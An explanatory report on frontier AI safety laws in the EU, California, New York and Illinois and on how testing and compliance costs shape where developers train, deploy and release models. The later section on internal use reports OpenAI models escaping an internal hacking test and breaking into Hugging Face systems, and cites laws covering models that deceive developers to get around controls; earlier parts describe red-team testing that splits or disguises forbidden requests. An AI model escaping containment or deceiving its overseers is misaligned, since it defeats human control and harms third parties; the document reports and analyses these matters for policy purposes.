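# How safety testing and regulatory costs affect where AI developers train, deploy and release models

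## Training, deployment, release and the rules that apply to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies build such models, and since 2024 lawmakers in the European Union and three US states have written safety rules for them. The rules apply to the developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, which EU law calls the provider. The developer must assess whether the model could contribute to a disaster, describe publicly how it handles that risk, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The rules differ in which models they cover, the deadlines they set and the fines for breaking them. These differences may give companies a reason to work or sell their products in one place rather than another. Governments have long worried that differences in taxes and pollution rules have the same effect.

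### From data centre to customer

An AI company can decide separately where to train, deploy and release its models, though talk of a company "leaving" a state or a country usually treats these decisions as one. To train a model, a developer passes a very large data set through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights. Before the final training run, researchers carry out experiments and generate data. The computing used for all of this, including the final run, is the developer's R&D compute. Few sites have enough chips and electricity for this work, and the developer may spread it over several of them, including in states where it has no other business.

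Engineers start and monitor training runs over a network, so a developer's research office can be in San Francisco or London while the chips are in Texas. The company's legal seat can be in a third place. Many US companies, for example, incorporate in Delaware but have little physical presence there.

Training produces a set of files that the developer can copy to whichever data centres will run the service, so a customer in Paris can get answers from a machine in Ireland or Virginia. Deployment, which means putting the model to use, often begins before customers have access, because developers give new models to their own staff for coding and research.

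Release, the next step, means making the model available outside the company, through an app or through a programming interface (API) that other software can call. A developer can do this country by country, and withholding a model here means not releasing it in one territory while releasing it in others. A developer can also limit release to selected organisations, known as trusted access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the White House's turn towards pre-release testing to Mythos's reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

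Publishing the weights is different because the developer cannot undo it. Anyone may then download and run the model, subject to a licence, and the developer no longer controls where the copies go.

So a rule can affect one of these decisions without affecting the others. A duty that applies to sales in the EU gives a developer some reason not to sell to European customers, but no reason to move a data centre out of Texas. If a duty applied only to training inside a state's borders, the developer could train in a neighbouring state and keep selling as before.

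### Testing before release

Pre-release evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. In a capability test, evaluators give the model tasks that would matter if a criminal used it or if it acted without supervision. For example, they may ask it to work through laboratory problems that a bioweapon maker would have to solve, break into a computer network, or finish a long engineering project alone. Good evaluators try hard to get a strong performance, because a low score is not reassuring if the testers made little effort. They give the model proper tools and, where possible, turn off its refusals. They compare the results with thresholds that the developer set beforehand.

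If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for misuse and tightens security around the weights. Testers then try to get past the safeguards by disguising forbidden requests or splitting them into innocent-looking pieces, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. How well the safeguards work depends partly on the form of release. A filter that works well on the company's own servers protects very little once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

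Outsiders do some of this work. CSIS reports that the US government's testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI that give it access to models before release. Developers also hire private evaluators. Most companies publish the results at launch in a document called a system card or model card.

Safety testing methods are unsettled, especially for agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said that earlier tests of an agent that books flights, for example, checked only whether the final booking was right, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, evaluators have to read the whole record of what the agent did, which takes more work than checking an answer.

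The US state laws mostly require developers to describe this practice. The largest developers have to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess models against them, apply safeguards and review the results before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. They also have to explain how they use outside testers. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires a specific test. It is therefore unsettled how much testing is enough, which leaves a good part of the cost of compliance uncertain.

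### The regimes in December 2026

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revised version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say the law goes a significant step further because it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

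The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The EU has a lower compute threshold, and its AI Office can also designate individual models that fall below it.

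| Regime | Covered developers | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) and Code of Practice | Providers of models on the EU market: basic duties from 10²³ operations, full duties from 10²⁵ or by designation | Basic: technical documentation, copyright policy. Full: evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure. The voluntary Code adds detail | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
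| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework and transparency report as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership and contact filing, with a share of the regulator's costs (large developers) | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
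| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit (large developers) | Filing and incident reports from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| US federal testing scheme | Developers that choose to take part | Give the government access for up to 30 days before release | Order of June 2026; framework final in August 2026 | None |

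The European fine is the only one in the table that rises with the developer's turnover. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the AI Act sets the ceiling at 3% of turnover or €15 million. The 7% ceiling that some reports cite applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. None of the three states created a comparable power.

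The Act states its four duties for the most capable models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified experts. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also covers more kinds of risk than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a company that sells in Europe has more to assess than one that sells only in the United States.

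The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A system card that contains the required information is enough. No official has to approve the report, and there is no waiting period. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a statement. In New York, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but not how dangerous the model is. The company must renew it every two years.

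Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and examines its internal controls. The audit does not test the safety of the model itself. The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. All this can happen after a model is already on sale, because audits are scheduled by date rather than by when a model launches. Carahsoft, a company that sells software to public bodies, gives the plainest statement of the Illinois fines.

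The laws that the states enacted mainly require publication and reporting, but earlier bills would have restricted training and release much more. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to have safety protocols, security measures and a means of full shutdown in place before training began. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what its successor dropped: those duties before training, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. New York's RAISE Act was also narrowed. The version the legislature passed banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If these versions had become law, the question of relocation would be quite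 different, because a developer would have had to meet a state's requirements before it could train or release a model.

The number of models these rules cover is uncertain, even though the thresholds are exact. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Epoch can only count models whose training compute it can estimate, so the real numbers may well be higher. They will also rise without any change in the law, because the thresholds are fixed while training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the state threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer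 is based.

### The federal level since October

The US government has chosen voluntary arrangements. President Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to give it access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), but gives officials no authority to block a launch. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

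Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) made a separate promise on 29 September by signing a White House accord on internal controls and audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. But Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. If they keep to that, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

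No federal statute overrides the state laws, but the administration has tried to limit them by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules displace some of them. The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an outline Trahan published on 19 November that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Illinois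 could then keep its audit requirement even if the federal one were less strict.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel in Washington on 1 December, where a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. The industry's speaker expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

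For now, developers plan around state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are so similar. Developers can use one framework and one system card for all three, so much of the work carries over, but the work for incident deadlines, filings and the audit does not.

### Two claims about the effect

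Some argue that such rules drive AI development elsewhere. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, argued at the December panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, of which the frontier laws are a very small part. Small businesses are also unlikely to meet the $500 million revenue test. A service that withdraws from a state changes where it sells, but that alone doesn't show that any developer has moved its training.

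The opposing view, best supported by the laws themselves, is that the rules cost too little to affect where developers train, deploy or release models. In the findings attached to the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature observed that the major developers already write and publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The law adds little to the costs of a company that would have tested its models and published the results anyway, and a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. This argument is weaker for Europe, where the fines are large and the duties wider. It also leaves out delay, which could cost a developer more than all the paperwork if a rule held up a launch by even a few weeks.

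If rules push development away, training sites, offices or releases would move away from the places that adopted a rule once it took effect. That shift would remain after accounting for electricity, chips, export controls, data protection and copyright, which also differ by place and are often credited or blamed for such moves. If the cost is too small to matter, developers would stay put and keep releasing models even in the places where they complain most. The record is short because California's law has applied for less than a year, European regulators have been able to impose fines only since August, and the New York and Illinois duties have yet to begin.

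## What triggers a legal duty and whether moving avoids it

A safety rule applies to a company only if the company has some link to a place, known as the rule's territorial trigger. The link may be training a model in that place, selling access to it there, using it in the company's own offices there, or doing other business there. Moving helps a developer avoid the rule only if it breaks this link.

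### Training, selling and doing business

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever the provider is based (Article 2, as worded in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Article 3 defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the EU market, and making available as supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include offering a model through an API, a cloud service, an app store, a web interface or a public download site (Bird & Bird, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

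These definitions don't depend on where a model is trained. Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Lawyers disagree about how much this covers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treated all of a model's training as outside the Act until someone deploys the model. A later, longer version of that analysis, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), leaves open whether the exclusion covers all of the training or only some of it.

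The exclusion gives little protection to a developer that later releases the model in Europe. The Commission counts a model's life from the large pre-training run, in which the model learns from its main data set, and Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the provider's duties apply throughout that life. The duties therefore cover work the developer did months before the release, wherever it did it. A company that releases its model in Europe, whether it is American or French, gains nothing under the AI Act by training in Texas rather than in France.

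If the French company moved its head office to Texas as well, it would take on the extra duty of appointing a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this duty applies to developers from outside the EU.

A developer can avoid the duties by keeping the model off the EU market, but ending its own European sales is not enough, because other companies may build the model into products they sell there. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that under the guidelines the original developer remains responsible for the model in that case unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

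New York's RAISE Act has a wider trigger, covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part" in the state. Any one of these activities is enough, so a developer that moves its training out of New York is still covered as long as New Yorkers can use the model. A developer could also block every customer in New York and still be covered because it has a research team in Manhattan. No court has yet decided how much work in the state counts as developing a model "in part". Gluck notes an exemption for accredited universities, but it covers only their academic research, so a company could not use it for a commercial model.

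The same three activities trigger the filing duty under Illinois's SB 315, so a large developer would have to give up the same things as in New York to avoid it.

California's SB 53 has no territorial clause of this kind. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained or initiated the training of a frontier model", without naming a place, and Gluck points out that it is not limited to companies based in California. A Californian court would still need some connection between the company and the state, which an office or paying customers would normally provide. A San Francisco developer that moved its training or its head office would therefore still be subject to the law as long as it kept its Californian customers. Splitting up the company would not help it avoid the law much either, because the $500 million revenue test counts affiliates together.

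| Trigger | Where it applies | What avoids the duty | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in a place | New York and Illinois, as one of several alternatives | Training elsewhere, if the developer also stops offering and running the model there | Training elsewhere and continuing to sell |
| Selling or offering a model in a place | EU, New York, Illinois | Withholding the model there; in New York and Illinois, also ending development and operation | Moving training, staff or the head office |
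| Doing business in a place | California, in practice | Ending both sales and operations there | Moving training alone |
| Using a model internally | The three states; disputed in the EU | In the EU, keeping the model away from European offices | In the states, keeping the model from customers |

None of these laws depends only on where a model is trained, perhaps because developers could easily avoid such a rule by training elsewhere. Copyright comes closer, since the law that governs copying can depend on where it takes place.

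### When moving or withholding pays

A developer gains by moving an activity if the move saves more than it costs. Costs that the developer would still bear after moving don't count as savings.

Suppose a state required every company that trains models there to pay for audits costing $4 million a year. (All figures here are hypothetical.) A developer that expected to train there for another five years would save $20 million in audit costs by leaving. If ending the lease, moving the chips and leaving them idle in the meantime would cost $60 million, the developer would stay unless the audits cost more than $12 million a year. If sales in the state triggered the duty instead, moving the training would not avoid the audits, and the developer would stay even if moving were almost free.

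The result can be different for a data centre that the developer has yet to build, because there is no lease to end and the developer only has to compare two sites. If the site across the border costs $15 million more over five years because electricity is more expensive there, avoiding $20 million in audits is enough reason to build there. A rule on training could therefore change where a company builds next while its existing sites stay where they are, and a study that looked only for closures would miss this effect.

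Withholding calls for a different comparison. A developer does better to withhold a model from a market if the profit it expects there is below the compliance cost specific to that market plus the expected penalties:

withhold if P < C + q × F

Here P is the expected profit in the market, C is the cost of complying with that market's rules, F is the fine and q is the chance of paying it. C excludes the cost of tests the developer would run anyway for its American release. Even a careful developer has to allow for some chance of a fine, because the AI Act states its safety duties broadly and a regulator may find the developer's tests inadequate.

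Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, which makes its maximum fine under the AI Act €600 million. It expects a profit of €200 million from releasing a new model in the EU, before compliance costs and any fine. Compliance would cost €30 million, and the developer puts the chance of the maximum fine at 5%, so the expected fine is also €30 million. That leaves an expected gain of €140 million, so the developer releases the model. It would withhold the model only if it put the chance of the fine above about 28%.

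Now suppose the developer already sells an older model in Europe and most customers would keep paying for it. The new model might then add only €50 million of profit, less than the €60 million it would cost, so the developer withholds it, at least until competitors with newer models begin to take its customers. A developer with a large European business can therefore still have a reason to withhold a particular model, because the decision depends on how much profit that model adds.

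The AI Act's maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide turnover, while the profit from releasing a model in Europe depends on European sales, so the reason to withhold is strongest for a company that earns a lot elsewhere and little in Europe. The state laws carry much smaller fines, which give developers less reason to withhold. If New York's rules cost a developer $2 million beyond what it already spends to comply with California's, and it were certain to pay the $1 million fine for a first violation, it would withhold the model only if it expected less than $3 million of profit from the whole state before those costs.

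Developers have little evidence for estimating the chance of a European fine. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office uses such requests before it opens formal proceedings, so they indicate that it is checking compliance but not how often a case will end in a fine.

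### One model for every market, or several

A developer that stays in a strict market must also decide whether to follow that market's rules everywhere else. If it does, the rules in effect reach customers in other places. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, named this the California Effect in 1995, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described the same pattern for the EU as the Brussels Effect. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of California's cancer warnings. A company selling products that contain certain chemicals could leave California, label only the goods it sells there, or label everything. Labeling everything is often cheapest, so shoppers in other states see the warning too.

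The effect also takes a legal form when other governments copy the strict rule. After 1970, California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States. Congress raised the national standards to California's level in 1990, and by 1994 twelve eastern states had asked to adopt California's next set.

Bradford gives five conditions under which companies voluntarily follow a strict market's rules elsewhere. The market must be large, its regulator must be able to enforce the rules, and its lawmakers must want strict ones. What they regulate must be hard to move outside their jurisdiction. Making separate versions of the product must also cost more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

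A rule can spread beyond its jurisdiction only if its target is hard to move. Rules on sales can therefore spread, while rules on training usually cannot, because a developer can move a training run but not its customers. Whether the developer then builds one version of a model or several depends mostly on the stage of development at which the rule applies.

In a hypothetical case, a strict market bans a certain kind of training data. Leaving the data out makes the model slightly worse and costs the developer $40 million in sales elsewhere, but a second training run with the data would cost $300 million, so the developer trains one model without the data and sells it everywhere. If the strict market instead required the app to refuse certain requests, refusing them everywhere might also cost $40 million in sales, but a setting that varies by country might cost $1 million. The developer would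 then offer two versions of the service built on the same weights.

Safety evaluations are closer to the training data case. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, it has the results for the same weights in every other market and saves nothing by ignoring them. But incident deadlines and filings are easy to keep separate by jurisdiction, since a company can report to New York within 72 hours without reporting to anyone in Texas.

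In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued that parts of the draft AI Act would have a Brussels Effect. Josephson, writing before California had a frontier AI law, agreed that similar rules in California would probably spread. He put the chance at about 80%, and gave the same figure for rules on personal data used in training. He put it at about 20% for rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, because there seemed to be little public demand for them and a developer could sell California an early copy of the model, saved before training passed the threshold, and sell the finished version elsewhere. These percentages are one researcher's judgement, but the objection about early copies is serious for the present laws because they all use compute thresholds.

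California has since passed a compute-based law, SB 53, so the demand was evidently there. The law requires documents rather than safety features in the model. A developer cannot usefully publish a safety framework for Californians alone, because anyone can read it on the company's website. Releasing an early copy of the model would not remove the duty to have a framework either, since the company would still have trained the full model. The Californian rule therefore does reach people elsewhere, but mostly by giving them information.

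Other states copied California, but this did not always make their rules stricter. New York weakened its bill to match SB 53, while Illinois went further than California by adding the audit. Only Illinois fits Vogel's pattern of states moving towards stricter rules.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign. A signatory that evaluates its models as the Code requires will also have better-tested models in the United States. But the largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so their signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed what they do elsewhere. Stronger evidence would be a test or safeguard that companies introduced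 for the Code and then applied to all customers. The Brussels Effect also requires the developer to stay in the EU market. A developer that finds it cheaper to withhold a model from the EU than to comply has no reason to adopt the EU's rules anywhere.

### Keeping a model in-house

If a duty begins only when a developer releases a model, the developer could avoid it by using the model only internally. Internal use can last for months even when a release follows. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Developers can use these internal models to help develop the next generation.

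In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's report found that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In a Lawfare article published that September, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) discusses the incident and argues that models may fall under the AI Act even if their developers never release them.

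Pistillo's legal analysis starts from the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface, tools and access to other software. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which Article 3 defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". A US developer that gave an unreleased coding assistant to its engineers in Dublin could meet that definition.

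The duties on evaluation and incident reporting apply to models, so the argument must also cover the model inside the system. It relies on recital 97 in the Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Engineers seldom work with a bare model, so on this argument most internal use in Europe would be covered.

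The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. A model that screens job applicants in Madrid affects people's rights, and one that answers customers' questions may be essential to a service. It is less clear whether a model that helps to write its successor qualifies. If engineers could not produce the next model on time without it, a regulator could plausibly call it essential, but a tool for summarising meetings is unlikely to qualify.

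The contrary reading begins with Article 2, which refers to both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only to placing on the market for general-purpose models. In ordinary language, a company that has never offered a model to anyone has not placed it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, on which the argument for coverage relies, also exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

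Recitals are a weak basis for either side because they can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. No article on scope provides that putting a system into service places the model inside it on the market. Pistillo also considers reading "placing on the market" to include any use in the provider's own business, which would make recital 97 unnecessary, but concedes that this would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". The best reply to the contrary reading is that the Act would then, oddly, cover a narrow AI tool that a company built for its own staff but not a far more capable general model used in the same office.

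Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that developers build and use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", which the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which separates research for a product from scientific work on a laboratory scale under controlled conditions. A small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour would probably count as science, but work to make better use of chips in commercial training runs would not. Size is an uncertain guide, since physicists do pure science with some of the largest machines ever built. But an AI research assistant that a company uses to build its next product would have difficulty meeting the "sole purpose" test on any of these readings.

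The Act could therefore plausibly cover a system that a developer's European staff use in product work, though neither side has a decisive argument. Coverage is much less likely when all the staff who use the model are in the United States. Pistillo considers whether the Act could still apply through its clause on systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, for example when researchers in Paris receive results that an unreleased model produced in California. That clause applies to AI systems, however, and would not obviously bring in the duties that apply only to models on the market. The simplest way for a US developer to avoid the dispute is to keep unreleased models away from its European offices, but its engineers there would then have to work with older tools, which would make those offices less useful to the company.

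A rule that takes effect at release gives a developer some reason to keep a model in-house, but usually a weak one. If the developer plans to sell the model later, internal use only postpones the duties, which cover the period from the start of training once the model is on the European market. A developer that never sells the model gives up all the revenue from it. In the earlier example, it would lose €200 million of European profit to save €60 million. A company is more likely to keep its best model to itself to gain a research lead over its competitors, with the lighter rules as an extra benefit.

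The authorities may still learn less about models that are never released. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the AI Act required this incident to be reported but may not require it for future ones. If the incident was not reportable, a developer could have a serious incident with a model it never releases without having to report it under the Act.

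This argument is weaker under the state laws because they mention internal use directly. In California and New York, a large developer's safety framework must cover how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and Illinois will require the same from 2028. California also requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, and to state in incident reports whether the incident involved internal use. California and New York both define an incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases risk, which can happen before any customer uses the model.

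Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, so most of its duties apply before release. The transparency report is required only when the company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A Californian developer that keeps a model in-house avoids this report, which it could largely have taken from its system card. It must still have a framework, send the summaries and report incidents.

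## What testing and compliance cost, compared with building a model

Whether a developer gains by moving or by withholding a model depends on its compliance costs. No developer appears to publish an audited figure for its spending on safety testing or on complying with safety rules. The most detailed public accounts of a company that builds frontier models are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's three main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. The company runs its computing power as a single pool and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), does not disclose how it decides to divide that pool among training, research and serving. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the cost of testing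 from its parts.

### The parts of the bill

The cost of computing for test runs is the easiest testing cost to estimate. It is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the tokens (small pieces of text) that the model reads and writes in each attempt, times the price per token. Suppose a developer gives an agent 500 tasks, lets it try each one ten times and values its computing at $5 per million tokens. If each attempt takes 2 million tokens, the whole test costs $50,000. If longer tasks take 100 million tokens per attempt, the test costs $2.5 million, and running it on four versions of the model costs $10 million.

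Testing its own model can cost a developer less than a customer would pay for the same computing. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, so tests worth $10 million at customer prices might use about $1.5 million of computing. Tests on idle chips might cost even less, because many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for capacity whether or not it is used, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, and when tests take chips away from paying customers, the company loses closer to the full $10 million.

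Staff may well cost more than the chips. Researchers have to design the tasks, build the software that runs them, read the agents' records and decide what the results mean. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If 1% of them worked only on safety testing, and each cost a hypothetical $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, the team would cost $53 million a year.

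Outside evaluators charge a fee and also take up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to give them secure access, answer their questions and sometimes prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Audits require less computing than these evaluations but more time from the developer's lawyers.

Some safety tests require people working in a laboratory, so developers can't speed them up by buying more chips. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology, evaluators can give one group the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with harmless versions of the relevant tasks. Paying 100 participants $1,500 a week for eight weeks would cost $1.2 million, before laboratory space, supervisors and materials.

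Safeguards can cost far more than the tests that show a need for them. A filter that checks every request adds to the computing cost of each one. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so a filter that raised that cost by 1% would have added about $24 million. Protecting a model's weights against theft requires guards, restricted networks and security engineers at every site that holds a copy.

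Documentation and legal work includes the safety framework, the report at release, incident procedures and filings with each authority. This work grows with the number of jurisdictions, though developers can reuse much of the text.

### What a rule adds

Compliance cost is the extra amount a developer spends because of a rule. If a company spends $50 million on testing and would have spent $45 million without the rule, its compliance cost is $5 million.

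Anthropic's statements suggest that the difference is small in California. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already follow. When it later presented the framework it had written for the law, it described much of the content as an evolution of what it had done since its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic supported the bill, so it had a reason to present the burden as light, and it gave no amounts. But the 2023 policy predates the law, and the New York legislature made the same observation about the other large developers.

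| Part of the bill | Cost grows with | What the present rules are likely to add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for test runs | Length of tasks, attempts, model versions | Little in the US states; more in the EU, where a developer must assess more kinds of risk |
| Staff | Number of risks and models | Some, mainly for reporting and record-keeping |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Number of models, depth of access | The yearly audit in Illinois; outside evaluation under the EU Code |
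| Laboratory and human studies | Participants and duration | Little, since the state laws require no specific test |
| Safeguards and security | Customer use, number of sites | Little in the states; possibly more in the EU, which requires developers to keep the model secure |
| Documentation and legal work | Number of jurisdictions | Most of the filings and incident procedures |

The signatories of the White House accord have already promised to hire external auditors, so Illinois's audit requirement may add only the difference in cost between the audit it requires and the one they would have bought anyway.

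The amount of testing a company would do without a rule can also change. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes a warning to investors that the company's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Suppose competition led a developer to cut its voluntary testing from $45 million to $20 million a year. A rule that kept its spending at $50 million would then cost it $30 million a year instead of $5 million, although neither the rule nor the tests had changed. This could happen in the EU, where developers must evaluate their most capable models. It is less likely under the state laws, which give developers more freedom to write a less demanding framework.

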